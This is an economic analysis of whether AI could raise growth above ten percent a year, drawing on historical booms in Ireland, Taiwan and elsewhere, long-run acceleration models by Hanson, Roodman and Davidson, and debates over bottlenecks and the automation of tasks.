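Macao's boom depended on gamblers from outside. The territory ended a casino monopoly in 2002, and China soon made it easier for mainlanders to visit. Macao had only about half a million residents, so visitors from a country of more than a billion could transform its economy. In 2020 the pandemic closed the border to these visitors, and Macao's GDP fell by more than half.

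Guyana's recent oil boom may become the longest run of very fast growth in any high-income country. If the IMF's forecasts are right, the country's output will have grown by more than ten percent every year from 2020 to 2029. But Guyana is no better a guide to growth in the United States than the Emirates were in the 1970s.

### Ireland

Ireland has had two very different episodes of fast growth. The first was a real boom. GDP grew by an average of between 9 and 10 percent a year from 1995 to 2000, as American companies built factories and offices there to sell to the rest of the European Union. Low corporate taxes and an educated, English-speaking workforce attracted them. Growth was slower just before and after those years, so Ireland never passes Werker's eight-year test.

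Much of Ireland's boom came from people who had not been working. Employment rose by about 40 percent between 1993 and 2000, from 1.2 million to almost 1.7 million, while unemployment fell from more than 15 percent to about 4 percent. Employment therefore grew by about 5 percent a year, and output per worker by roughly 4 percent. Ireland was also catching up, since it had been poorer than most of western Europe at the start of the decade.

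The second episode resulted mostly from changes in company accounts. In July 2016, Ireland's Central Statistics Office announced that GDP had grown by 26.3 percent in 2015. Multinational companies had moved assets to their Irish subsidiaries, particularly intellectual property such as patents and software. When an Irish subsidiary owns a product's design and pays a factory in Asia to make it, national accounts can record the sales as Irish exports, even though the goods never pass through Ireland. The profits add to Irish GDP without a matching increase in Irish jobs.

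An economy that grows 26 percent in one year needs to average only 7.9 percent in the other seven to pass Werker's eight-year test.

Irish statisticians responded by creating modified gross national income, known as GNI\*. They start with the income of Irish residents, which leaves out profits that belong to foreign owners. They then subtract three items:

- the depreciation of intellectual property that companies have moved to Ireland
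- the depreciation of aircraft that leasing companies own there
- the retained income of foreign companies that have moved their headquarters to Ireland for legal or tax purposes

The result has been less than two-thirds of GDP in recent years.

When discussing quarterly figures, Irish commentators usually compare GDP with modified domestic demand, which measures spending within Ireland and excludes purchases of leased aircraft and imported intellectual property. The two measures can move in opposite directions. Claffey (2026) reported in *Domestic economy grows 3.1% in first six months of the year* that GDP rose by 10.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026 while the domestic economy shrank. Over the first half of the year, the domestic economy grew by 3.1 percent.

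American trade policy caused some of the recent swings in Irish GDP. Multinationals rushed exports to the United States in 2025 to avoid new tariffs, so GDP surged and then fell for two quarters, according to The Irish Times' *Irish economic growth stalls slightly in second quarter* (2026). GDP rose again, by a provisional 5.5 percent, in the third quarter of 2026, which The Irish Times' *Irish economy grows by 5.5% in GDP terms in third quarter* (2026) attributed to multinational exports.

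Ireland's economy is large enough to distort euro zone growth figures, as The Irish Times' *Ireland's economy drives faster-than-expected euro zone growth* (2026) noted. If Ireland makes up about 4 percent of the bloc's GDP, 5.5 percent growth there adds about 0.2 percentage points to euro zone growth, enough to give the bloc a respectable quarter when it would otherwise have been flat.

Ireland's experience is a reason to be cautious about future claims of AI-driven growth. AI models and the software around them are also intellectual property that a company can move between countries. A small country that became the legal home of a leading model could report very high growth even if its residents earned and produced little more than before.

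### Taiwan

Taiwan is the most interesting current case because it is rich, has about 23 million people, and its growth of more than ten percent is not a recovery from a slump. Its economy grew by 8.76 percent in 2025, according to Cedar News' *Taiwan raises 2026 GDP growth projection to 13.28% on strong AI demand* (2026).

On November 27, 2026, Taiwan's statistics agency raised its growth forecast for 2026 from 11.05 to 13.28 percent. EconoTimes' *Taiwan Raises 2026 Real GDP Forecast to 13.28% on AI Demand* (2026) notes that this would be the fastest growth since 1978, when Taiwan was still a poor country catching up. Third-quarter GDP was 14.39 percent higher than a year earlier.

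The boom comes from building the equipment that AI runs on. Taiwanese companies make most of the world's advanced chips and assemble many of the servers that contain them. American cloud companies have been buying these in huge quantities. The statistics agency expects real exports to rise by 23.96 percent in 2026 and household consumption by only 4.74 percent. It expects private investment in buildings, equipment and other fixed assets to rise by 14.90 percent as suppliers expand to meet demand.

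By a rough calculation, household consumption, which makes up about 45 percent of Taiwan's GDP, contributes about 2 of the 13.28 percentage points of growth. Private fixed investment, a little over a fifth of GDP, contributes about 3. The remaining 8 points or so come from net exports, government spending and changes in inventories, and exports probably account for most of them. Some of the investment also depends on foreign demand, because companies are building factories to fill foreign orders.

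Economists in Taiwan disagree about how widely the boom has spread. The Taiwan Institute of Economic Research considers the gains concentrated among AI-related suppliers, according to EconoTimes' *TIER Raises Taiwan's 2026 GDP Estimate to 12.34% on AI Demand* (2026). The Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research credits domestic demand as well as exports, as Focus Taiwan reported in *Taiwan economic growth in 2026 to be highest in 39 years* (2026). Both can be right, since high profits at chip companies pay for wages, dividends and new factories. Consumption growth of almost 5 percent would be strong in most rich countries but is far below GDP growth.

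Taiwan is still far from sustaining ten percent growth. Its growth would average 11.0 percent over 2025 and 2026, but the agency expects it to slow to 6.51 percent in 2027. At those rates, the economy would have to grow by 10.3 percent a year for the five years after 2027 to average ten percent over eight years.

That would be difficult because Taiwan needs foreign spending on AI equipment to keep rising. If cloud companies double their spending one year and hold it there the next, Taiwan's exports double and then stop growing, so they no longer add to GDP growth. The agency also warns that tighter American export controls or local opposition to data centres could disrupt demand.

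An export boom the size of Taiwan's would also add little to growth in a much larger economy. The agency expects Taiwan's goods exports to reach $938.6 billion in 2026. If they grew by the same 24 percent as total exports, the increase would be about $180 billion. That is less than 1 percent of a $30 trillion economy such as the United States, and part of it pays for imported components. Countries also cannot all grow by selling to a booming market abroad, because buyers can keep spending more on chips only if their income grows or they spend less on other things.

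Taiwan's growth is evidence of how much companies are willing to spend on AI, but not evidence that AI makes other industries more productive. Railway builders in the 19th century also prospered before anyone knew which lines would be profitable.

Taiwan's case is evidence against one version of the historical objection, that a rich economy can't grow by more than ten percent in a year without overheating. Taiwan is building chip plants, hiring engineers and finding enough electricity to do it, and the agency expects consumer prices to rise by only 2.07 percent in 2026. If AI created similar demand across a whole economy, many more industries would need scarce workers and materials at once, so the same pace would be harder to reach.

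Singapore, another rich Asian exporter, shows why one year of very high growth is weak evidence that a country can sustain it. Its GDP grew by 14.5 percent in 2010, but it had barely grown in 2009, during the global financial crisis, and growth averaged 7 percent over the two years. Werker's list of countries that sustained growth of 6 to 7 percent includes Singapore from 1978 to 2007. By the end of that period, it was one of the richest places in the world.

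### How the cases do on the four tests

None of these cases passes all four tests. Taiwan and the United States are the only ones with more than ten million people, and neither sustained its growth for long enough, unless the American count begins in the Depression. The small resource and gambling economies grew for long enough but relied on one industry.

Fast growth usually starts in one industry or place, so it may be too strict to require broad growth in the first few years. Even without the size test, there would be no clear precedent, because the small economies also fail the test of breadth or duration.

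| Case | Recorded growth per year | Eight years at ten percent | Broad | Ten million people | New ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1939–44 | 14.0% | Only if counted from 1935 | No, mostly war production | Yes | Yes, but output then fell |
| Emirates, 1973–81 | At least 10% | Yes | No, oil and construction | No | Yes |
| Macao, 1999–2009 | At least 10% | Yes | No, gambling and tourism | No | Yes |
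| Qatar, 2000–09 | At least 10% | Yes | No, oil and gas | No | Yes |
| Guyana, 2019–25 | 35.7% | Yes, counting from 2016 | Partly, with oil money | No | Yes |
| Ireland, 1995–2000 | 9–10% | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ireland, 2015 | 26.3% | No | No, company accounts | No | Mostly on paper |
| Singapore, 2010 | 14.5% | No | Partly | No | Partly a rebound |
| Taiwan, 2025–26 | 11.0%, including a forecast | Not so far | Partly, led by AI hardware | Yes | Yes |

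## Whether the long history of accelerating growth changes the odds

Most of the evidence against ten percent growth comes from the last 150 years, when growth was steady. If growth normally accelerates over the long run, that period may be a poor guide to the future. Anyone in 1750 who relied on the historical record would have ruled out the growth of the next two centuries.

### World growth by era

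Maddison's *The World Economy* estimates that world population grew by only a sixth between the years 1 and 1000, while income per head did not rise. From 1000 to 1820, population grew fourfold and income per head rose by about half. The first two rates in the table follow from these estimates, and the next three are averages from the OECD's edition of the book. The last comes from Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), which finds that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019.

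| Period | World GDP growth per year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 0.02% | about 4,500 |
| 1000–1500 | about 0.2% | about 400 |
| 1500–1820 | 0.3% | 231 |
| 1820–1950 | 1.6% | 44 |
| 1950–98 | 3.9% | 18 |
| 2000–19 | 3.7% | 19 |

Part of the jump in growth after 1950 came from population growth, which peaked at 2.1 percent a year worldwide in 1968, and from many poorer countries catching up, rather than from progress at the frontier.

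The output figures before 1820 rest mostly on estimates of population, for which Maddison writes in *The World Economy* (2003) that the evidence is fullest. To estimate output from population, economic historians have to assume an income per head. The economist Brad De Long found that before the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per head, and he projected this relationship back into prehistory, as Equitable Growth explains. Maddison preferred to assume that incomes in Asia and Africa stayed constant from 1500 to 1820. Over the first millennium, income per head falls from $467 to $453 in Maddison's figures but rises from $404 to $494 with De Long's method, according to Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*.

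Roodman's own series starts in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, in 1990 prices. He takes his early population figures from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whom he quotes: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." He uses an error range of plus or minus 100 percent for 10,000 BCE, 75 percent for the year 1 and 25 percent for 1700.

Growth has clearly accelerated over the long run. In *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, the economist Benjamin Jones repeats Lant Pritchett's argument that incomes cannot always have grown at modern rates. If US income per head had already been growing at 2 percent a year before 1870, it would have been about $150 in 1720, too little to keep anyone alive. It is much less clear whether growth rose smoothly or in a few jumps. Davidson thinks the true rate could have been roughly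 constant from 5000 BCE to 1600.

### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, modelled history as a few long periods, or modes, each with a constant growth rate. A faster mode starts as a small part of the economy, keeps growing at its own pace and eventually outgrows the old one. Farming populations, for example, grew for several thousand years before farming dominated the world economy.

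If *x* is output from the old mode and *y* is output from the new one, total output is:

*Y* = (*x*<sup>a</sup> + *y*<sup>a</sup>)<sup>1/a</sup>

When *a* is 1, the two add up. A higher value makes the switch more sudden, and a value near zero stretches it out. Hanson fitted the growth rates, dates and values of *a* to De Long's estimates of world output, with newer population figures for the period before 10,000 BCE.

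| Mode | Years for output to double | When it became the larger part | *a* for the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 | 2 million BCE | – |
| Farming | 909 | 4856 BCE | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 | 2020 | 0.094 |

The world economy grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If a new mode of growth outpaced industry by a similar factor, world output would double every week or two. Hanson thought this could happen within a century, though his methods of dating it gave years from 1976 to 2120.

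Two transitions are too few to establish a pattern, and the fit also overstates recent growth. Doubling every 6.3 years means growth of 11.6 percent a year, so in Hanson's preferred version the world was already heading for more than ten percent growth without any new mode. At the halfway point in 2020, his formula gives a rate midway between those of farming and industry, or about 5.7 percent, but actual growth from 2000 to 2019 averaged 3.7 percent. De Long's figures allow for better and more varied goods, but that accounts for only about 0.7 percentage points of the difference.

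### Roodman's accelerating curve

Roodman, then a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy, fitted a smooth acceleration instead. In its simplest form, the growth rate depends on how large world output, *Y*, already is:

growth rate = *s* × *Y*<sup>B</sup>

The constant *s* sets the pace. If *B* were zero, the growth rate would never change. Roodman estimates *B* at 0.55 from data going back to 10,000 BCE, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent. Each doubling takes less time than the last, and the curve reaches infinity after 1 / (*B* × current growth rate) years.

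Standard growth theory produces a similar curve if an economy invests its output in increasing every input, including technology. Roodman illustrates this with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, produces one unit of output, and doubles all four inputs over a generation. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy now has four times as much to invest, so in the next generation it adds four units of each input instead of one. Each input triples, from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold, to 36.

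Real history was less smooth, so Roodman added random shocks and simulated 10,000 alternative histories. Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these simulations. When he ran them forward from 2019, the median path reached infinity in 2047, and the chance of never doing so was about 1 in 10<sup>69</sup>. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable, and does not expect infinite output. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, the explosion turned into a collapse.

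An earlier extrapolation of this kind has failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. Instead, the population growth rate has halved since 1968.

Roodman also tested how well his model would have predicted output at each date using only earlier data. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations, and in 1870 and 1913 it was above the 90th. The Industrial Revolution was therefore a sharper break than the model allows. Since 1990 output has been lower than the model predicts, between the 20th and 30th percentiles according to Davidson.

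Roodman's model treats the slow growth of recent decades as a temporary shock and puts growth in 2020 at about 7 percent, roughly twice the actual rate. If the simple formula starts from the actual rate of 3.7 percent instead, the date when output becomes infinite moves from 2047 to about 2069, and growth passes 10 percent around 2050.

Davidson built a variant that also starts from current growth. He measured how much the growth rate had changed each time world output rose by 60 percent, then drew future changes at random from those past changes, giving more weight to recent ones. The median date for growth above 30 percent was 2093, with a 15 percent chance that it would never happen.

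The curve also describes total output, which before 1800 mostly reflects population. When Roodman fitted it to output per head, the median simulated history exploded by 6600 BCE. This seriously weakens the curve as evidence about mature economies, where ten percent growth would have to come almost entirely from output per head. The long record of output per head looks more like near-stagnation followed by one large rise.

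### Davidson's explanation

A curve that fits the past is a weak reason to expect acceleration to resume, unless something explains why growth sped up and why it then stopped speeding up. Davidson argues that for most of history, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output again. Because people can share ideas freely, this loop made growth faster as the population grew.

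Some of the best evidence comes from the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five regions that had been isolated from one another since about 10,000 BCE: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. By 1500 their levels of technology ranked in the same order as their starting populations. The odds of this happening by chance are 1 in 120. But population may not be the reason, since Eurasia also seems to have had better plants and animals to domesticate.

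The feedback loop between output and population broke around 1880, when people in the leading countries began having fewer children as they became richer. Extra output then raised living standards instead of population, and growth in these countries stopped accelerating. Davidson concluded that falling birth rates contributed more to this change than ideas becoming harder to find, because in several growth models, growth would have kept accelerating through the 20th century if higher output had still led to more people.

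AI that could replace human workers would restore the loop, because companies could use extra output to build more AI. On this account, growth has been steady since 1880 because the economy can't turn extra output into more workers.

Davidson put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10 percent in his main text and at about 30 percent in an appendix. The lower figure is a minimum and the higher one his best guess, although he wrote that on another day he might have said anything from 15 to 60 percent. He reached it in three main steps:

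1. There is a 45 percent chance that AI able to do any remote job will exist by 2080.
2. If it does, there is an 80 percent chance that it would tend to cause explosive growth.
3. There is a 75 percent chance that no unforeseen bottleneck would prevent this.

Multiplying these gives 27 percent, and Davidson allowed a little more for other causes. He chose the 45 percent probability of such AI by 2080 in 2021. Someone who now considers it almost certain by that date would multiply the other two steps and get about 60 percent.

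He gave only an 8 percent chance that world output per head would grow by between 5 and 30 percent a year for more than 20 years without an explosion. In his view, then, ten percent growth is more likely to be a stage on the way to faster growth than a rate the economy would settle at.

He lists China's boom as an objection to his argument, because even China never sustained growth of more than 10 percent. He also cites it as evidence that societies can handle rapid change, since 30 percent is only three times as fast as large economies have already grown. That evidence supports 10 percent growth better than 30 percent, because 10 percent growth doesn't require building faster than China did.

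### Benjamin Jones's objections

Benjamin Jones reviewed Davidson's paper and found growth of 30 percent very unlikely. He objected to the argument that because growth had already risen tenfold once, from 0.3 to 3 percent, it could do so again. That multiple depends on the starting rate, which nobody knows well. If growth was once 0.03 percent, it has risen a hundredfold, and if it was once zero, the multiple is infinite. The rise in percentage points, about three, is much more certain, and there is no historical example of a rise of nearly 30.

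Davidson replied that an economist in 1600 could have dismissed 3 percent growth in the same way. He also suggested counting only rates that lasted for several doublings of world output, which would exclude starting rates very close to zero.

An increase in growth from 2 to 10 percent looks plausible as a ratio, since it is a fivefold rise, smaller than the tenfold rise Davidson cites. It looks unprecedented in percentage points, since a rise of eight points is more than twice the increase Jones considers well established. Which comparison is more informative depends on why growth rose in the past.

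Jones also found the total change hard to imagine. Growth of 30 percent for 25 years would make people about 700 times richer, which he rounds to 1,000. Over all of history, US income has risen to only about 100 times what a person needs to survive. Davidson answered that much early progress went into supporting more people, so income per person understates it. At 10 percent growth, people would be about 11 times richer after 25 years, so Jones's objection is much weaker.

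Jones expected physical and political obstacles too. The move from horses to aircraft required new airports and left stables unused, and pilots and airlines would resist whatever made aircraft obsolete. Davidson thought AI could raise incomes greatly without new infrastructure, by giving everyone expert medical, legal and business advice. Jones replied that such services would become cheap and shrink as a share of the economy.

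Jones and Davidson disagreed about how tightly this would limit growth. If AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income would rise by 50 percent on Jones's calculation and quadruple on Davidson's. Spread over 15 years, those gains amount to 2.7 and 9.7 percent a year, so this assumption could determine whether ten percent growth is achievable.

By the end of the exchange, Jones conceded that 30 percent growth was more plausible if it lasted only a limited period, such as a decade. Even a decade at that rate would raise output more than 25 years of 10 percent growth would.

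### Whether East Asia's booms count as a precedent

In the 2023 Asterisk debate, the economist Matt Clancy and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu assumed that AI could do most or all human tasks. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century, or about 20 percent a year, for at least a decade. Besiroglu put the probability at 65 percent and Clancy at 10 to 20 percent.

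Besiroglu cited East Asia's booms as a reason not to start from a very low probability. Clancy agreed that they made another episode of double-digit growth more believable. But he pointed out that economists don't usually attribute the booms to a sudden influx of intelligence, and that earlier transformative inventions had not raised US growth. Besiroglu answered that none of those inventions could replace human labour in general.

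Clancy and Besiroglu disagreed less about the precedent than their probabilities suggest. Both accepted that double-digit growth had happened and could happen again, and neither treated East Asia as evidence that AI would cause it. They disagreed mainly about how quickly AI would take over the remaining human tasks. Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow automation, while Besiroglu expected most of it to happen within a few decades.

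### How quickly past accelerations arrived

In Roodman's data, world growth first passed 0.03 percent around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. Davidson argues that because these intervals have been shrinking, a third tenfold rise could come within decades. But two intervals are very little to extrapolate from, and growth is still far below 30 percent more than a century after it first passed 3 percent.

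The Industrial Revolution raised growth over generations, both in Britain and worldwide. In Maddison's data, world growth averaged 1.6 percent a year in 1820–1950 and 3.9 percent in 1950–98. Between the midpoints of those periods, growth rose by about a quarter of a percentage point per decade. An increase in US growth from 2 to 10 percent in one decade would be about 30 times as fast.

Roodman's curve doesn't support such a sudden jump either. In his model, growth rises because output has already risen. If the simple formula starts from actual growth in 2019, the world economy has to become almost six times as large before it grows at 10 percent a year. People who expect 10 percent growth in the 2030s think AI will raise the growth rate first and the economy will become much larger afterwards. Their dates depend on forecasts about AI and get little support from the long-run record.

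Hanson's model allows a very abrupt change. In one of his examples, a new mode raises the growth rate by only 6 percent of its previous level in 2041, the first year anyone would notice it. Within six years, the economy grows by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years. Growth is this fast because he assumes output would double about every two weeks.

A new acceleration should be visible in parts of the economy before it shows up in GDP, as it was early in the Industrial Revolution, when manufacturing outpaced other industries. Davidson describes seven tests that the economist William Nordhaus used to look for such signs in US data. Five suggested that explosive growth was not approaching, and the other two implied that it would arrive around 2100 if trends continued. As a result, Davidson lowered his probability of explosive growth before 2040 but barely changed it for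 the second half of the century. Nordhaus's data ended in 2014, before the current boom in AI investment.

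## How AI could lift growth above ten percent in theory, and what could hold it back

In most growth models, growth has stayed steady because production and research need people, whose numbers grow slowly. If AI could do their work, the same models allow growth of ten percent or far more. Economists who use these models disagree mainly about how much of the work AI would have to take over and how quickly it could.

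### When machines can do the work of people

For a whole economy with capital *K* and labour *L*, output in the Solow model is:

*Y* = *A* × *K*<sup>α</sup> × *L*<sup>1−α</sup>

With the American capital share, α, of about 0.4, doubling capital without adding workers raises output by only 32 percent.

Automation weakens these diminishing returns. When capital does tasks that used to need people, the capital share, α, rises and extra machines add more to output. With a constant workforce, long-run growth in this model equals the growth rate of technology divided by 1 − α. The table assumes that technology improves by 1 percent a year, roughly the American rate.

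| Capital share | Extra output from doubling capital | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 32% | 1.7% |
| 0.6 | 52% | 2.5% |
| 0.8 | 74% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 87% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 93% | 20% |
| 1 | 100% | No limit |

At a capital share of one, labour drops out and output is simply *A* × *K*. If the country invests a share *s* of its output, and a share δ of its capital wears out each year, capital grows at this rate:

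growth = *s* × *A* − δ

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) describes *A* in this case as "how many machines a machine can build per year". If *A* rises too, growth keeps speeding up. For example, the robots might double in number one year and triple the next.

Capital is unlikely to earn all of a country's income, because production also uses land and other natural resources. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5 percent. They calculate that if capital earned the other 95 percent, long-run growth would be more than ten times as fast as with a capital share of a third.

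Growth could still take a long time to reach ten percent, though. American capital is worth about three years of GDP, so each dollar of it produces 33 cents a year. If the country invests 21 percent of its output and 5 percent of its capital wears out each year, a capital share of 100 percent gives growth of 0.21 × 0.33 − 0.05, or 2 percent, the same as now. To reach ten percent, each dollar of capital would have to produce 71 cents a year. With a capital share of 95 percent and technology improving by 1 percent a year, growth would start at 2.9 percent and take about a century to reach ten. Replacing labour removes the old limit on growth, but how fast the economy then grows depends on how cheap and productive the replacement is.

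### A growing workforce of AI systems

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, worked out how cheap it would have to be. In their model there is no technological progress at all, and the economy invests in ordinary capital and in AI systems that can each do one person's work. Output grows by more than 30 percent a year if the cost of one AI worker is below this limit:

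*s*<sup>10/7</sup> × $150,000

To estimate the cost of an AI worker, they assumed it needs as much computing power as a human brain, which they put at 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. That much computing power cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. At that cost, a country could reach 30 percent growth by saving 20 percent of its output, a typical rate for a rich country.

The result depends heavily on how much computing the brain does, which nobody knows. If the true figure is ten times higher than assumed, an AI worker would cost $150,000 and the country would have to save everything it produced. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that hardware prices halve about every 2.5 years. At that rate, falling prices would offset the tenfold difference in a little over eight years.

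They also leave out wear and tear. If AI systems and other capital wore out at 20 percent a year, the same investment would produce ten percent growth instead of 30. Robots would add to the cost, with an industrial welding robot priced at around $100,000 in 2015. The starting stock was also small. By their estimate, all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the American labour force.

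Without new technology, these workers would have to make more of what people already buy. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this makes rapid growth harder, but point out that giving everyone in a rich country the living standard of its wealthiest residents would multiply GDP many times over without any inventions.

### AI that produces ideas

They think AI could also transform growth by speeding up research. In a semi-endogenous model, AI researchers would restore the feedback loop that Davidson describes. Extra output would pay for more AI researchers, and their ideas would raise output again.

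Growth accelerates in such a model if

α + λ / β > 1

where λ / β measures how much extra research eventually improves technology. Erdil and Besiroglu take a value of 0.32 from Bloom and colleagues' work on how ideas are getting harder to find. The capital share then only has to exceed 0.68. This partly answers a criticism in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*, which treats explosive growth as the product of a special case in which capital has no diminishing returns. With research in the model, capital can have diminishing returns and growth still accelerates.

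Progress in one field also helps the others, since better software can design better chips, and better chips run more software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research as a network with two feedback loops. In the technological loop, advances in one sector speed up research in another. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth in the model becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the tendency of ideas to become harder to find.

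In semi-endogenous theory, the level of technology, *A*, grows at the rate *R*<sup>λ</sup> / *A*<sup>β</sup>, where *R* is research effort. If software does all the research on software, so that *R* rises in proportion to *A*, the growth rate is proportional to *A*<sup>λ−β</sup> and progress speeds up only if λ exceeds β. With λ at 1 and β at 3, the values that roughly fit the whole US economy, progress still slows down. With β at 0.2, Charles Jones's estimate for computer chips, every doubling of *A* makes progress 74 percent faster.

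In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues automate all software research and 5 percent of the research in other sectors. Growth in the model becomes infinite within six years. Real growth can't become infinite, so the result suggests that something outside the model would have to stop the acceleration. The simulation also starts from fully automated software research, which AI companies are still working towards. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues note in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they plan to use their models to develop the next ones.

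It is uncertain how strong these loops are. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring the returns to research "off the balanced growth path" as future work. Existing estimates come from economies that were growing steadily, but the theory describes what happens when growth is no longer steady.

### Bottlenecks

An economy in which AI does most of the work can still grow slowly if the rest of the work improves slowly. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) builds on the economist William Baumol's observation that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming and manufacturing, often shrink as a share of GDP, while many services expand. Food has become so cheap that people in rich countries spend little of their income on it, so another big improvement in farming would do little for total growth. Growth is limited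 by whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve".

Suppose AI makes half of an economy grow by 20 percent a year while the other half grows by 2 percent, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. (An elasticity below one means that people can't easily replace one with the other.) The economy grows by 10.3 percent in the first year but by only 4.6 percent in the eleventh. By then the fast-growing half's output has become so cheap that it accounts for only about a sixth of spending.

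In Jones and Tonetti's model, every task is essential, and total output can never exceed what the scarcest task, or "weak link", allows. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP, and they calculate that unlimited free software would raise GDP by less than 2 percent. Unlimited free output from all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise it by 18 percent, or 1.7 percent a year if spread over ten years.

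### A worked example

These numbers are small partly because the calculation leaves out what the displaced workers do next. A simpler economy shows how much that matters. It has no capital, its workers are spread evenly over many tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Output is one divided by the average of 1/*x* across all tasks, where *x* is the amount of work done on a task. AI reduces the cost of half of the tasks, measured by initial spending, to zero.

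1. At the start *x* is 1 for every task, so the average of 1/*x* is 1 and output is 1.
2. AI supplies unlimited amounts of half the tasks. For these, 1/*x* falls to zero. The average drops to 0.5 and output doubles.
3. The people who used to do those tasks move to the other half, so *x* doubles there. The average drops to 0.25 and output reaches 4.

Jones and Tonetti stop at the second step because they hold everything else fixed. Erdil and Besiroglu include the third step, as did Davidson when he told Benjamin Jones that income would quadruple. If *f* is the share of tasks that people still do and σ is the elasticity, output rises by a factor of *f*<sup>−1/(1−σ)</sup> when workers move to those tasks and *f*<sup>−σ/(1−σ)</sup> when they don't.

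If everyone displaced from cognitive work found work in the remaining manual jobs, output in Jones and Tonetti's example would rise by about 48 percent instead of 18. With an elasticity of 0.5, output would double.

A one-off gain can still produce very fast growth if it arrives quickly, which is Erdil and Besiroglu's third route. The table shows the average growth it adds while half of all tasks are becoming free.

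| Elasticity between tasks | Total gain in output | Spread over 10 years | Over 20 years | Over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, workers stay where they are | 2-fold | 7.2% | 3.5% | 1.7% |
| 0.3, workers move | 2.7-fold | 10.4% | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| 0.5, workers move | 4-fold | 14.9% | 7.2% | 3.5% |
| 0.7, workers move | 10-fold | 26.0% | 12.2% | 5.9% |

A fourfold gain averages ten percent a year only if it is complete within about 14 and a half years, or 18 if ordinary growth of 2 percent continues alongside it. The same gain could therefore produce either the fastest growth in American peacetime history or a few decades of respectable growth, depending on how long it takes. Afterwards, growth falls back to the rate at which the remaining tasks improve.

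The elasticity of substitution matters as much as the speed. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of between 0.45 and 0.87 for capital and labour in the United States. Over that range, making half of all tasks free multiplies output by between 3.5 and about 200. These estimates describe how firms have substituted capital for labour in the past, and the elasticity between the tasks AI automates and the tasks it doesn't could be quite different.

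Calling AI's work "free" also exaggerates what it could do. If AI added only nine times as much work as people do now on every task, output could rise to at most ten times its current level, even with full automation.

### How slowly weak links might give way

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the feedback loop in which automation produces ideas and ideas lead to more automation. If automation continues at its historical pace, US growth rises gradually, reaching only 2.5 percent by 2075. If machines everywhere instead improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. But this second simulation starts with growth at 4.2 percent, about twice the actual rate, so the real economy is already behind the projected path.

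Long-run growth depends on whether machines can eventually do every task. If they can, growth explodes. If people always have to do some of the tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them, which is 0.5 percent a year in the simulation. In the version based on historical automation, the two paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years, so during that time no one could tell from GDP which path the economy was on.

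*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) argues that the two groups disagree largely about how serious such bottlenecks are. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) replies from the optimists' side. It agrees with much of Charles Jones's analysis but predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, because it expects AI to automate the remaining tasks much earlier than Jones's scenarios allow.

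History can't settle that argument. Jones and Tonetti have good reason to base their main simulation on 70 years of automation, but in those years people had to design each new machine for a particular task, and a general-purpose AI worker might spread differently. Optimists still have to explain how it would spread to physical work. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* points out that most jobs require action in the physical world, and that people who predict explosive growth tend to be vague about this. They usually assume that more brainpower would quickly solve robotics, but the field may need real-world experiments that take time however clever the researchers are.

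### The objections Erdil and Besiroglu take seriously

Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine counterarguments and judged each unlikely or very unlikely to rule out growth of 30 percent. Some of their answers look different when the threshold is ten percent.

Governments could require human supervision of AI in courts and hospitals, or restrict the largest training runs. The paper argues that the economic and military rewards of AI would be too great for such rules to last worldwide. Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers defeated the bans. The argument is fair for the rest of the century but less convincing for the next 15 years, because even a decade's delay could keep growth below ten percent for most of that time.

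Automation might also be slow because some tasks, particularly physical ones, need far more computing power and data than others. Erdil and Besiroglu think the longest plausible delay is about 30 to 40 years. Growth would come late in such a transition, since the last tasks to be automated are the ones that limit total output. They concede that even a 10,000-fold rise in world output would not be explosive if it took 80 years, though that is still growth of 12 percent a year.

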